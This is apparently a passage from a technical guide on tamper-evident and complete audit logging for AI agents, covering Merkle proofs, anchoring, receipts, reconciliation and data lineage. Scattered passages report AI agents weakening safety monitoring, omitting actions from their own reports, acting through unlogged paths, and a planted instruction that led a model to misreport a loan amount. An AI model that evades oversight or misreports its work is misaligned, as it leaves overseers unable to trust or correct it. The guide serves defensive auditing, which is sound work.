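A hash chain is cumbersome when the company wants to show a customer a single record. The customer has to follow the chain from that record to a head they already trust, which can take millions of hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that this would require about 800 MB of data for a random event in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 KB for the paper's own design, which uses a Merkle tree.

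A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For the four records of the support run, with a, b, c and d as their hashes, it looks like this:

- left = H(a, b)
- right = H(c, d)
- root = H(left, right)

To show that record 2 is in the log, the company gives the customer the record, a and "right". The customer hashes the record to get b, combines a and b to get "left", and combines "left" and "right" to get the root. If the result equals a root the customer already trusts, the record was in the log when the company computed that root. The hashes the company supplies are called an inclusion proof, and they don't reveal the text of the other records.

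The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of events the tree can hold. A hundred events need seven levels, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 7 × 32 = 224 bytes. A million events need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and the proof takes 640 bytes.

An auditor who saved an old root also needs to check that the log has only grown since then. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses a second kind of proof for this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries and now receives a new root for seven. The log's operator sends one more hash, which covers entries 5 to 7. The auditor combines it with the saved root and compares the result with the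 new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. Other cases can need more hashes, but at most one more than the number of levels in the tree, so a log with a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach designed their tree for an operator whom nobody trusts, even at the start, so its security depends on people asking for proofs. Whoever submits an event has to pass the signed root on to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. If the operator knows that nobody will check a certain root, it can tamper with the events behind it without detection.

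### Two mistakes in building the tree

Each of the two mistakes below can let two different sets of records share one root, though both look like minor programming details. Bitcoin uses a Merkle tree to commit to the payments in each block, and its design included both mistakes.

The first mistake is to hash records and pairs of hashes in the same way. Two 32-byte hashes side by side form a 64-byte string, which someone could present as a record. The string's hash would match one already inside the tree, so an inclusion proof would confirm a record that nobody logged. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates that an attacker could use a related trick to convince a simple Bitcoin client of a fake payment with about 2⁸¹ attempts. That is still a great deal of computing, but it is over a hundred trillion times less than the 2¹²⁸ attempts the design should have required.

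Certificate Transparency prevents a record from being confused with a pair of hashes by adding one byte to the front of each input before hashing it, 0 for a record and 1 for a pair. Removing the flaw from Bitcoin after its launch has been harder. The list of related work in Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* shows that developers were still discussing a ban on 64-byte transactions in 2026.

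The second mistake was in how Bitcoin handled an odd number of records. The tree combines records in pairs, so Bitcoin paired the leftover record with a copy of itself. Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, showed that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root. An attacker could repeat a payment in a valid block and send the altered block to another computer. That computer would reject the altered block, remember its hash, and then never request the valid block, which has the same hash.

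With this flaw, an agent's log would have the same root whether the run ended with one email record or with that record repeated. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder duplicates the last entry when the number of events is not a power of two, as with their usual batch of 100. Each of their records has a sequence number, so a verifier who checks the numbers would notice the repeated record, but one who checks only the root would miss it.

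Certificate Transparency builds its Merkle tree without copying entries. It puts the first k entries in the left subtree, where k is the largest power of two smaller than the total, then splits the rest the same way and leaves a single remaining entry unpaired. The list [a, b, c] therefore has the root H(H(a, b), c), while [a, b, c, c] has a different root, H(H(a, b), H(c, c)). A hundred entries split into groups of 64, 32 and 4. Each of the first 96 entries has a proof of seven hashes, and each of the last four has a proof of four hashes.

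### Epoch roots and anchoring

An agent may run for months, so a recorder can't wait until the end to build its tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder closes a tree after a fixed number of events, called an epoch. If Mₜ is the root of the tree for epoch t, the recorder computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

where || means joining two strings of bytes. For the first epoch, it uses 32 zero bytes as the previous value. The epoch roots form a hash chain of their own. If someone removes all of epoch 12, the root of epoch 13 no longer fits the one before it. An event that never reached the recorder leaves no such gap, because no hash ever covered it.

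A company that holds the log and all its keys can still rebuild all the records, trees, epoch roots and signatures. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this weakness in an open-source package of the same name, which keeps a hash chain of an AI agent's actions. An operator could delete an embarrassing day's records and recompute the rest of the chain, and the file would pass every internal check. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, therefore wants an outside party to store the number of records and the head hash at regular intervals. For the toy chain, that party would store a count of 4 and a head hash of 451.

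Storing a fingerprint with an outsider in this way is called anchoring. The outsider doesn't need to see the records. The Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain as the outsider, which is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte epoch root and a pointer to the previous root.

### Which layer detects which attack

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran an ablation test, adding the layers one at a time to see what each contributed. They altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

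| Attack | Structured records only | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the configurations raised a false alarm. The hash chain failed to detect the change at one of the ten positions, the last event, for the same reason that employee 417 could become 418 in the toy chain. The 90% detection rate depends on where the researchers placed their alterations. In a log of 10,000 events, only the newest is exposed in this way, but after an incident that may well be the event someone wants to change.

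The Merkle layer caught that alteration because the recorder had already stored the event's hash when it closed the epoch. This works only if the attacker can't also replace the stored hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their detection rates assume the verifier has certain evidence, and that detecting a truncated log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

No check on a single log can reveal a fork, because both versions have correct links, trees and epoch roots. The test exposed forks by comparing the forked epochs with roots that the original recorder had already published.

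### Cost and the exposed window

Events recorded since the last anchor remain exposed. If the recorder publishes a root at 14:00 and an attacker takes over the machine at 14:01, the attacker can rewrite that minute's events without contradicting anything an outsider holds. More frequent anchors shorten this window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the window and the cost for 100,000 events, at a rate of one per second, on Ethereum's main blockchain and on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on the main chain in batches.

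| Events per epoch | Exposed window | Cost on layer 2 | Cost on the main chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The $2.30 is the cost of 1,000 anchors that each use 91,800 units of gas, which is how Ethereum measures computation to charge for it. At an assumed $0.000000025 per unit, one anchor costs about 0.23 cents. The researchers measured the gas in 100 transactions on a test network but assumed the price, so the dollar figures will change with the market.

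The window also depends on how busy the agent is. A support agent that produces one event every ten minutes would need almost 17 hours to fill a 100-event epoch. A company with such an agent should close epochs on a timer as well, say every five minutes, even if they contain only one event.

The recorder itself adds little delay. With every layer switched on, it took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logs. Most of the extra time went into the hash chain. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing an epoch and signing the transaction for the blockchain. A production system could do both steps in the background.

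Most of these figures come from synthetic workloads, in which a program generated the tool calls. The only real data was 38 events from five runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. Delays were shorter in those runs, but none included approvals or delegations, the events that matter most in a dispute. The detection results come from a single run with a fixed sequence of events. More runs would probably change them little, since the hashes either match or they don't, but testing a different kind of attacker might change them a lot.

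### Choosing an anchor

A blockchain is only one of several places to lodge a fingerprint, and the Agent Flight Recorder's developers didn't test it against the others.

| Anchor | What the outside party does | What the verifier relies on | Does it expose forks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Signs hashes of the log at intervals | The holder of the signing key | Only if recipients compare copies |
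| Timestamp authority | Signs a hash together with the time | The authority | Not by itself |
| Transparency log | Publishes entries in a list that only grows | The log's operator | Only if everyone sees the same list |
| Independent witnesses | Sign a log's root only if it extends the last one they signed | A sufficient number of honest witnesses | Yes |
| Public blockchain | Stores the root permanently | The chain's continued operation | Yes, for a known recorder |

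*Signed digests* are already available to many companies. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud service, delivers a digest file every hour containing a hash of each log file from that hour. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, and AWS signs it with a key that customers don't hold. The checking tool works backwards through the digests and, according to AWS, reports any period it can't validate. An administrator at the company therefore can't secretly alter last week's files. The method doesn't help in a dispute with AWS, because AWS writes the logs and signs the digests.

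A *timestamp authority* can prove that a record existed before a complaint arrived. But it signs any hash it receives, so a company could have two versions of its history timestamped on the same day and later produce whichever one suits it.

*Transparency logs* make such a choice harder because their entries are public. The Go programming language uses one to store the hash of every version of every software module. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker who publishes a malicious version can't hide its entry. In Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the user's software receives an entry, an inclusion proof and the log's signed root together, and can check all three without contacting the log again. Someone still has to read the log, because a false entry can remain there for years if nobody looks for it.

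Public logs also take time to respond. Rekor, a transparency log for software signatures, takes a few seconds because it processes entries in batches, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. An agent's harness shouldn't wait for a response before each tool call. It can write the record locally, continue, and anchor the epoch root a little later.

The operator of a transparency log could still show one list to the customer and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues concede that Certificate Transparency's own checks don't prevent this, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Once two users hold different histories, the operator can never merge them again without breaking the hash function. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) therefore describes a forked view as permanent and easy to detect. To detect it, users have to compare the histories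 they received.

*Witnesses* make that comparison automatically. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a log's new root only after checking a proof that it extends the last root the witness signed. A single witness can confirm that a log only grows, but exposing forks requires several witnesses and a rule that users accept a root only if enough of them have signed it.

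Suppose there are 15 witnesses and users require 8 signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If users require 10 signatures, at least five witnesses would have to sign both. In general, with M witnesses and N required signatures, a fork needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses.

The Transparency.dev network had 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but a single team was responsible for all of them, so they are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be. Other organisations have begun to run their own witnesses, including a network operator, as IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page shows. Witnesses also don't read the entries, so they would sign the root of a log in which an employee is recorded as approving the email even if nobody did.

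With a *public blockchain*, the parties don't need to agree on an intermediary in advance. Anyone with the record and its proof can check them against the published root, even if the company that ran the agent no longer exists. The verifier must know which recorder is official, because otherwise the company could run two and choose between them later. Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator publish its recorder's identity, and if two roots are published for the same epoch, the earlier one counts. They also warn that an operator may delay its anchors, which nobody will notice unless someone watches for them. If the company loses the records, the 32 bytes on the blockchain prove only that something existed.

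Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They expect a transparency log or timestamp authority to be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when two companies have agreed on an auditor, and they reserve blockchains for parties that have no agreed intermediary.

The support company and its business customer already have a contract, so they could name a witness in it. They could also anchor each other's logs with almost no extra effort. Schneier and Kelsey proposed in their conference paper that machines exchange the heads of their hash chains and record them in their own logs. If the support company's harness attached its current head hash to every email, the customer would hold dated hashes of the log before any complaint arose. If the company later rewrote the records those hashes cover, the customer could prove it.

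## Finding events that were never recorded

If the support agent sent a second email at 14:09 and the harness never recorded it, every link in the hash chain would still hold, and the customer's copies of the head hashes would still match. Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect the records that exist, but they don't show that the log is complete, meaning that it contains every event it should. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder.

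### Why an intact chain can't prove completeness

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails a and b, both with valid approvals. In the other, it also sends email c, which nobody approved, and leaves c out of its log. Both histories produce the same log, so an auditor who reads only that log can't tell which one happened and has to answer "undecidable", as with the missing approval field earlier.

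The same reasoning applies to any log that only the audited company writes. A dishonest company could produce the same log as an honest one by omitting a violation. Signatures and outside anchors don't change this, because they cover only the entries the company chose to submit. Such a log therefore can't show that every action followed the rules.

Refuting the claim that every email the agent sent was approved is much easier than proving it. An auditor needs evidence of one email that the agent sent and a complete approval log with no approval for that email. This shows that the claim is false, even if many other records are missing.

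Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues that is consistent with the proof. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### How events go missing

An agent may reach a tool by a path that the gateway doesn't cover. If the support agent can run shell commands, it might send mail from a script instead of calling the email tool. The gateway would then record at most the command that started the script.

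A crash can leave an action unrecorded. If the mail service accepts an email and the harness fails before writing the log entry, the customer has the email but the log has no record of it.

Logs also lose entries under load, as QuickLog2 did in the stress tests described earlier. A logger usually holds new entries in a memory buffer before writing them to disk, and the buffer overflows when events arrive too fast. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker can cause such losses deliberately by flooding the harness with events, and their own design doesn't solve this.

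The operator may leave entries out, for example by switching off the recorder for an hour or filtering events before they reach the chain. Agents may also communicate through a channel that nobody thought to log. The package server that OpenAI's agents used for messages in July 2026 could have been such a channel.

Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others. For example, faster logging prevents buffer overflows but doesn't help with a script that bypasses the recorder.

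### Writing the record before the action

The simplest protection against a crash is to write the record before taking the action. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this. For each step, the system writes the agent's proposal, the decision on it and any human approval to a signed, hash-chained log. It releases the action only once those entries are on disk.

In the support case, the log would contain the email's recipient and text and the employee's approval before the mail service received anything. If the machine then crashed, an auditor would find an entry for an email that may or may not have gone out. This is still far better than an email with no entry, because the auditor knows which email to ask the mail service about.

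Janus enforces this order on only one of its two paths. It can run as a proxy in front of tools that use MCP, where it holds each call until the entries are on disk and never forwards a refused call. Developers can also connect an agent to Janus through a software library, but then the agent's own program carries out the action and could do so even after a refusal. The refusal would be in the log, but the payment would appear only in the payment system's own record. All of Arslan's tests with a real model used this weaker path.

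Arslan killed the program 225 times at different points in 14 scenarios, and every interrupted run resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted one. In a separate 72-hour test, the log had no integrity violations across 81,033 rounds of killing and restarting the process that writes it.

In a test of the backup copy, Arslan killed the main process and promoted the copy, which lacked one in 40 of the entries that Janus had already confirmed. The shortened log still passed verification. Waiting for the copy to store each entry before releasing the action would prevent this loss but lengthen the delay.

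The delay is already noticeable on a busy system. The median was 5.4 milliseconds for one step at a time, 13.5 for eight at once and 65.9 for 256 at once, which is well over the target of 25. Real delays could be longer, because the test machine's virtual disk may have confirmed some writes before completing them.

One entry may also stand for two actions. If a tool's server crashes while Janus is delivering a call, the server may receive the same call again after it restarts. The proxy doesn't pass on the identifier that would let the server recognize the repeat, so a customer could receive two emails for one recorded release.

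Writing the record before the action works only if the action can't happen any other way. *Proof of Execution*, a related design by Rhodes and Kang that Arslan discusses, makes this assumption explicit by requiring the component that carries out actions to hold credentials that nobody else has.

### Making every change of state write an entry

A stricter method is to design the program so that it cannot change its state without adding to the log. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) does this with an architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only part of the system's state and can only propose changes. A central component checks every proposal against fixed rules. In the basic design, only this component can change the shared state or write to the log.

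Suppose the system has a budget of $100,000, and two agents propose purchases of $45,000 and $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The central component approves whichever proposal it processes first and rejects the other. It writes one entry for each decision, including the reason for the rejection.

According to Sterling's audit-log theorem, every decision adds exactly one entry, no other step adds any, and the program never changes an entry after writing it. An approval entry contains the action and the time. An entry for a proposal that was rejected or passed to a person also includes the rule that failed and the reason.

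The proof covers every kind of step the program can take. Only approving, rejecting or escalating a proposal changes the log, and each adds one entry. Approval is the only step that changes the shared state, so the state cannot change without adding a log entry.

The theorem covers only changes to this shared state. An agent may call a model or other tools while preparing a proposal, and the log doesn't record those calls. If the support agent sent an email at that point, the theorem would still hold, but the email would not appear in the log. To ensure that emails are logged, developers would have to allow only the central component to trigger them.

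The theorem also describes only a mathematical model of the program, so the running code may still contain bugs. Sterling therefore recommends an additional monitoring layer. The proof does not cover the harness, so it does not guarantee that signals from other organisations are recorded faithfully.

### Counters and phase markers

Numbering the records makes some omissions visible. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expired in October 2026, proposes rules for this. SCITT is a proposed standard for registers of signed statements. The draft requires every "material" action, such as a payment or access to regulated data, to produce exactly one record. An independent custodian stores the records and rejects any whose number isn't next in the sequence.

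A gap in the numbering appears only if the missing record already had a number. Suppose the database query, the email and a follow-up call are records 5, 6 and 7. If someone removes the email's record after numbering, the custodian receives 5 and then 7, and rejects 7. If someone removes it before numbering, the follow-up call becomes record 6 and the sequence has no gap.

A gap in the numbering can reveal that a record was suppressed only if the record already had a number, so the draft is only partly right that gaps can reveal suppression even when an attacker controls the software that captures events. The draft lets either the operator's software or the custodian assign the numbers, but the operator's software handles the event first in both cases. The numbers would be more useful if a party that the action depends on assigned them. For instance, a mail gateway could number every email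 it accepts, and the company would then have to account for every number.

A harness can also mark the start and end of each phase. When the support run enters its approval phase, the harness writes an opening marker. When the phase ends, it writes a closing marker with the number of events in between. A missing closing marker suggests that the phase was interrupted. If the closing marker gives a count of three but the log contains only two events, one was probably lost.

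These markers are good at catching accidents, since a crash is unlikely to both remove an event and correct the count. But an operator who edits the log can write markers to match it. The markers also don't help detect missing events in a phase if the harness never wrote its opening marker.

### Receipts from the service the agent called

The service that receives an agent's call has its own evidence that the call took place. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, uses this in a protocol called Sello, which works as follows:

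1. The agent presents an access token containing its owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature prevents anyone from substituting a different key.
2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
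4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks their signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. The service needs about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create a signed receipt, which is 467 bytes long.

The protection a receipt provides depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs the receipts with a key the model doesn't have. This exposes cases where a model's output reports a mailbox search that never ran. It doesn't protect against the company that runs the software, which can discard any receipt it chooses.

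Sello can't record actions that involve no participating service. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. Regular "heartbeat" receipts might help, but the protocol doesn't yet specify them. A service could also conspire with the agent's operator to issue false receipts.

The transparency log is another weak point, because its operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by requiring services to publish in several independent logs.

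The largest obstacle is adoption, because services have little reason to issue these receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026. For now, most companies have to rely on records that other parties already keep for their own purposes.

### A worked reconciliation

Financial auditors compare two sets of records in both directions, and Zhao applies the same method to agents. Checking the agent's log against the provider's records tests whether the logged events happened, and checking the provider's records against the log tests whether the log left anything out.

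Suppose the support agent's log for March lists 1,000 sent emails, and the mail provider has 1,004 receipts for the same account. The totals alone aren't enough to tell how many emails are missing from the log. It might lack four, or it might lack ten and list six that were never sent.

The auditor therefore has to match individual entries by the message number that the mail service returned for each email. Emails sent around midnight at the start or end of the month need extra care, because the two systems may date them differently.

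Suppose every one of the 1,000 records matches a receipt, and four receipts remain. The auditor then looks for other evidence about each one:

| Extra receipt | Other evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same recipient and text as a logged email, two seconds later | One email went out twice |
| B | The harness crashed in the same second | The email left before the harness recorded it |
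| C | The sending device was an employee's laptop | A person used the agent's account |
| D | The email came from the agent's server, with no crash and no similar logged email | The agent used an unlogged path, or someone left out the record |

The receipts show that the provider accepted four emails that have no entry in the agent's log. If the agent's system sent all four, the log covers 1,000 of 1,004 emails, or 99.6%. If an employee sent C, it covers 1,000 of 1,003, or 99.7%. A company can therefore use the receipts to get the total it needs to calculate the action coverage rate proposed by Nian and colleagues, at least for emails sent through this provider.

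The receipts don't show whether email D broke a rule. To show that it did, the auditor needs evidence that the agent sent it, and an approval log that is complete for the period and contains no matching approval. If the company has lost the approval log for that hour, the verdict is "undecidable", because someone may have approved the email. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure.

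More than four emails may be missing from the log, because an email sent through a second provider would appear in neither the log nor the first provider's receipts. Even if 1,000 records matched 1,000 receipts perfectly, that would show only that the log covers emails sent through the first provider.

Bills and network logs can widen the comparison but contain less detail. A bill may give only a monthly total, which can reveal a discrepancy but not which email caused it. A network log lists connections to services nobody expected the agent to use, though encryption usually hides what the agent sent. Neither is independent evidence if the team that runs the agent can edit it.

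Zhao suggests naming a second record-keeper for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing the two sets of records. A company that already sends all its email through one gateway may need to do little more than give a different team control of the gateway's log.

### A gateway with attested code

Reconciliation finds missing records afterwards, but a company might also want to prove that its gateway was recording properly all along. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it loaded. An outsider could compare that statement with a published version of the gateway instead of trusting the company's word that nobody had disabled the recorder.

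The researchers leave finding unrecorded events to future work. They note that an attacker might obtain the signing key or find a channel outside the protected area.

Attestation shows only which code the gateway ran, and even a correctly working gateway has no record of a call that bypassed it. The company's tools should therefore reject any call without a credential that only the attested gateway holds.

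### Keeping the agent away from its records

An agent routinely edits files and its own memory, and a rollback can cut off the end of its session history. If the audit log were stored with this data, an agent could accidentally destroy evidence by undoing a failed task. Shah and Kathrotia prevent this by keeping audit records in a separate store, which also holds the list of active approvals.

In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent should have no control over the recorder's settings, since a recorder that is switched off produces no records to protect.

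An agent's summary of its work cannot replace a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that reports covered, on average, 9.4% of the actions in their sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report only four claims, so much of the omission is ordinary summarizing. But the share of omitted actions was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

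### Unlogged channels and false results

Comparing records can't reveal an action that appears in none of them. If an employee copies the agent's draft from the screen into a private email account at home, neither the gateway nor the company's mail provider has any trace of it. The company can close some of these channels by restricting what the agent and its users can reach, but it can't prove that none remain.

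A complete log can also accurately record false information. Suppose the support agent calls a redaction tool, which replies that it has removed all customer details when it has removed none. The gateway records the reply correctly, the tool's operator signs a matching receipt, and reconciliation finds no discrepancy.

Similarly, in Arslan's lending experiment, an instruction planted in one application led the model to report a requested loan of €4,000 instead of €40,000. Janus recorded the €4,000 figure and used it in its payment checks. Finding the error required someone to read the original application.

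## Tracing an output back to the data the agent read

Even if the support run's records are all genuine and complete, they only list events in order. The complaint is about one sentence in the email: "Harbour Foods pays €18,000 a year for the same plan." The recipient had asked about its own renewal and should never have seen another customer's price. An auditor needs links between the records to find out where that sentence came from.

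### The lineage graph

The W3C's PROV standard describes such links as a graph with three kinds of node. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process that uses or produces data, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program that is responsible. The main arrows show which entities an activity used, which ones it generated, and who was responsible for it. PROV's "agent" covers much more than AI agents, so "responsible party" is a clearer name for it here.

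*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C PROV standard to AI agents. It treats an AI agent as one kind of responsible party, tool runs and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. It also links each model call to the model's name, provider and settings. Database rows, retrieved passages and memory entries can be added to the same graph as entities.

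Developers mark each tool's function with one extra line of code and wrap the program that calls the model. The recording software, Flowcept, captures inputs and outputs as the agent runs and adds the arrows automatically.

Souza and colleagues designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one and an AI agent picks an option. Each decision affects the next, so one wrong choice could spoil many layers. A query can trace a bad decision back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, or forward to the layers it affected. The researchers ran such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer, but they didn't measure how often the queries find the true cause of an error.

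### Tracing one sentence of the email

The support run, with invented details, gives this graph:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch page | Web address | Web page text | AI agent |
| Query database | Search terms | 40 customer rows | AI agent, through the support account |
| Recall memory | Memory store | Copy of entry 12 | Harness |
| Call model | Customer's question, web page, 40 rows, entry 12 | Second draft | AI agent |
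| Approve | Second draft | Approval | Employee 0417 |
| Send | Second draft, approval | Email | AI agent, for the company |

The auditor starts at the email and follows the arrows backwards. The email came from the second draft, and the model wrote that draft from a prompt with 43 parts: the question, the web page, the 40 rows and the memory entry. A text search finds "Harbour Foods" and "18,000" together only in row 17 and memory entry 12. Entry 12 links back to a conversation with Harbour Foods a week earlier.

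The graph has reduced 43 possible sources to two, but it can't show which one the model used. The company needs to know because the remedies differ. If the price came from row 17, the database query should return only the requesting customer's data. If it came from entry 12, the company has to delete the entry and follow its arrows forwards to find other emails it may have reached.

The search worked because names and numbers usually stay the same when copied. It would have found nothing if the email had said "a food company near you pays rather less".

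### Links a log can and can't record

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on tracing agents' evidence and actions. They distinguish nine relations between the parts of a run, which fall into four families:

| Family | Relations | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | The model call used row 17 | Usually read it from the harness's log |
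| Derivation | Derive | A summary came from ten messages | Determine whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Causal | Depend on, trigger | Without row 17, the draft would differ | Change the input and run the step again |
| Semantic | Support, contradict, invalidate | Row 17 confirms the price | Read and compare both texts |

A more detailed log doesn't show whether an output depended on a particular input, because that requires knowing what would have happened with a different input. A company could record every token (a word fragment the model processes) and still not know whether a particular row of data affected the output. Wang and colleagues therefore advise logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge by a fixed standard whether evidence supports a claim.

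The survey also recommends labelling every link with its origin. The harness may have emitted the link during the run, a person or model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it. A citation that the agent wrote is a declared link, the weakest kind. None of the benchmarks the survey catalogues tests the whole chain from source to output.

### Summaries, merged memories and sub-agents

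The chain often breaks when a model rewrites text. Suppose the harness condenses thirty earlier messages, including the web page, into one paragraph. It can link the paragraph to all thirty, but an auditor then can't tell which message a particular claim came from. If the paragraph also takes the lowest trust level among those messages, the customer's words become untrusted because the web page is.

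Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or tracking the source of each claim. A harness can also replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the other messages unchanged. In a coding benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents solved as many tasks with placeholders as with summaries, at lower cost.

Merging memories can remove the limits on how an agent may use a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. An agent may update a user's profile if the user says "I live in Seattle", but it should ask first if the claim comes from a third-party report. Both claims can end up in memory as "The user lives in Seattle".

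Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations that contained the same claim, but the claim had the user's authority behind it in only one conversation of each pair. They tested seven ways of writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorized claim became a memory that implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims.

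The 48 of 49 figure measures how widespread the problem is, not how often it happens. On average, 74.0% of the unauthorized claims never reached memory, 8.2% reached it with their limits intact, and 17.8% gained authority. Of the claims that reached memory, about 68% gained authority. In a test that forced models to keep the claim, instructing them to preserve its source cut the rate at which claims gained authority from 55.8% to 9.9%.

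A memory's link to its source conversation is also useless if the company deletes that conversation, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the source messages for as long as the memory exists.

When one agent hands work to another, the chain of records has to continue across both agents' logs. Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* describes an agent A that reads a customer database and sends a summary to agent B, which writes the reply. Each record contains the number of its parent record, and the summary's record also states that A aggregated the data. The records in this example have only one parent each, but a summary drawn from forty rows and a web page would need several. The documentation lists the linking of records as a planned feature.

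### How much lineage is enough

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which agents share results calculated from databases. In its example, a finance agent calculates a churn rate, the share of customers who leave, from three tables, one of which contains customers' incomes. The result, 0.114, doesn't reveal anyone's income, but the marketing department isn't allowed to read incomes, so it couldn't have calculated the rate itself.

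Their system stores the columns behind each result. Let C₁ to Cₖ be the columns used in each step, S the sensitive columns, and P the columns the requester may read. The system releases a stored result only if

(C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) ∩ S ⊆ P

The requester must be allowed to read every sensitive column used to produce the result. The churn rate uses income, which marketing may not read, so the system refuses the request.

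In simulations without this check, leak rates were 18.8% for a five-table database and 25.5% for an eight-table one. With complete lineage, the rule guarantees that no result with a forbidden column behind it gets through. Sangaraju and Vissa then left out part of the lineage:

| Share of each step's columns recorded | Leak rate, five tables | Leak rate, eight tables |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.3% | 10.3% |
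| 75% | 0% | Above 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

This is the source of the finding that blocking measured leakage requires recording 75–90% of the lineage. Partial records can be enough because a single recorded forbidden column blocks a result. But 90% is not a safe threshold in general. If a calculation uses ten columns and only income is forbidden, a recorder that misses one column at random will miss income 10% of the time, and one that always misses income will never block the result.

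The system can also miss an indirect source. If someone calculates a risk score from income and stores it in a new column, the system can't trace results based on that score back to income unless someone recorded the link.

Sangaraju and Vissa recommend extracting the columns automatically from each database query, because agents' own reports are hard to check. Their extractor has trouble with views and stored procedures, which can hide the underlying columns, and no comparable extractor exists for emails.

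### Sources named inside the text

A web page can contain the line "Source: company price list, approved by Finance". Whoever controls the page can write that, so the harness has to attach the source itself:

1. It gives each tool call a number and stores the tool's name and arguments.
2. When a result arrives, it matches the result to that number.
3. It writes the source and trust level into separate fields, which the text can't change.
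4. It links every later copy or summary to that record.

The record then gives the address the harness fetched, and the line about Finance remains part of an untrusted page. The timing matters because, once the text is in the prompt with everything else, only its wording indicates where it came from. Matching results to calls also stopped the forged source line in the replay study described earlier, from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026).

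The source recorded with a piece of text shows how the text entered the system, but not who wrote it. A row from the company's own database may include both a price and a note that a customer typed into a web form. The harness should give the note a lower trust level than the price.

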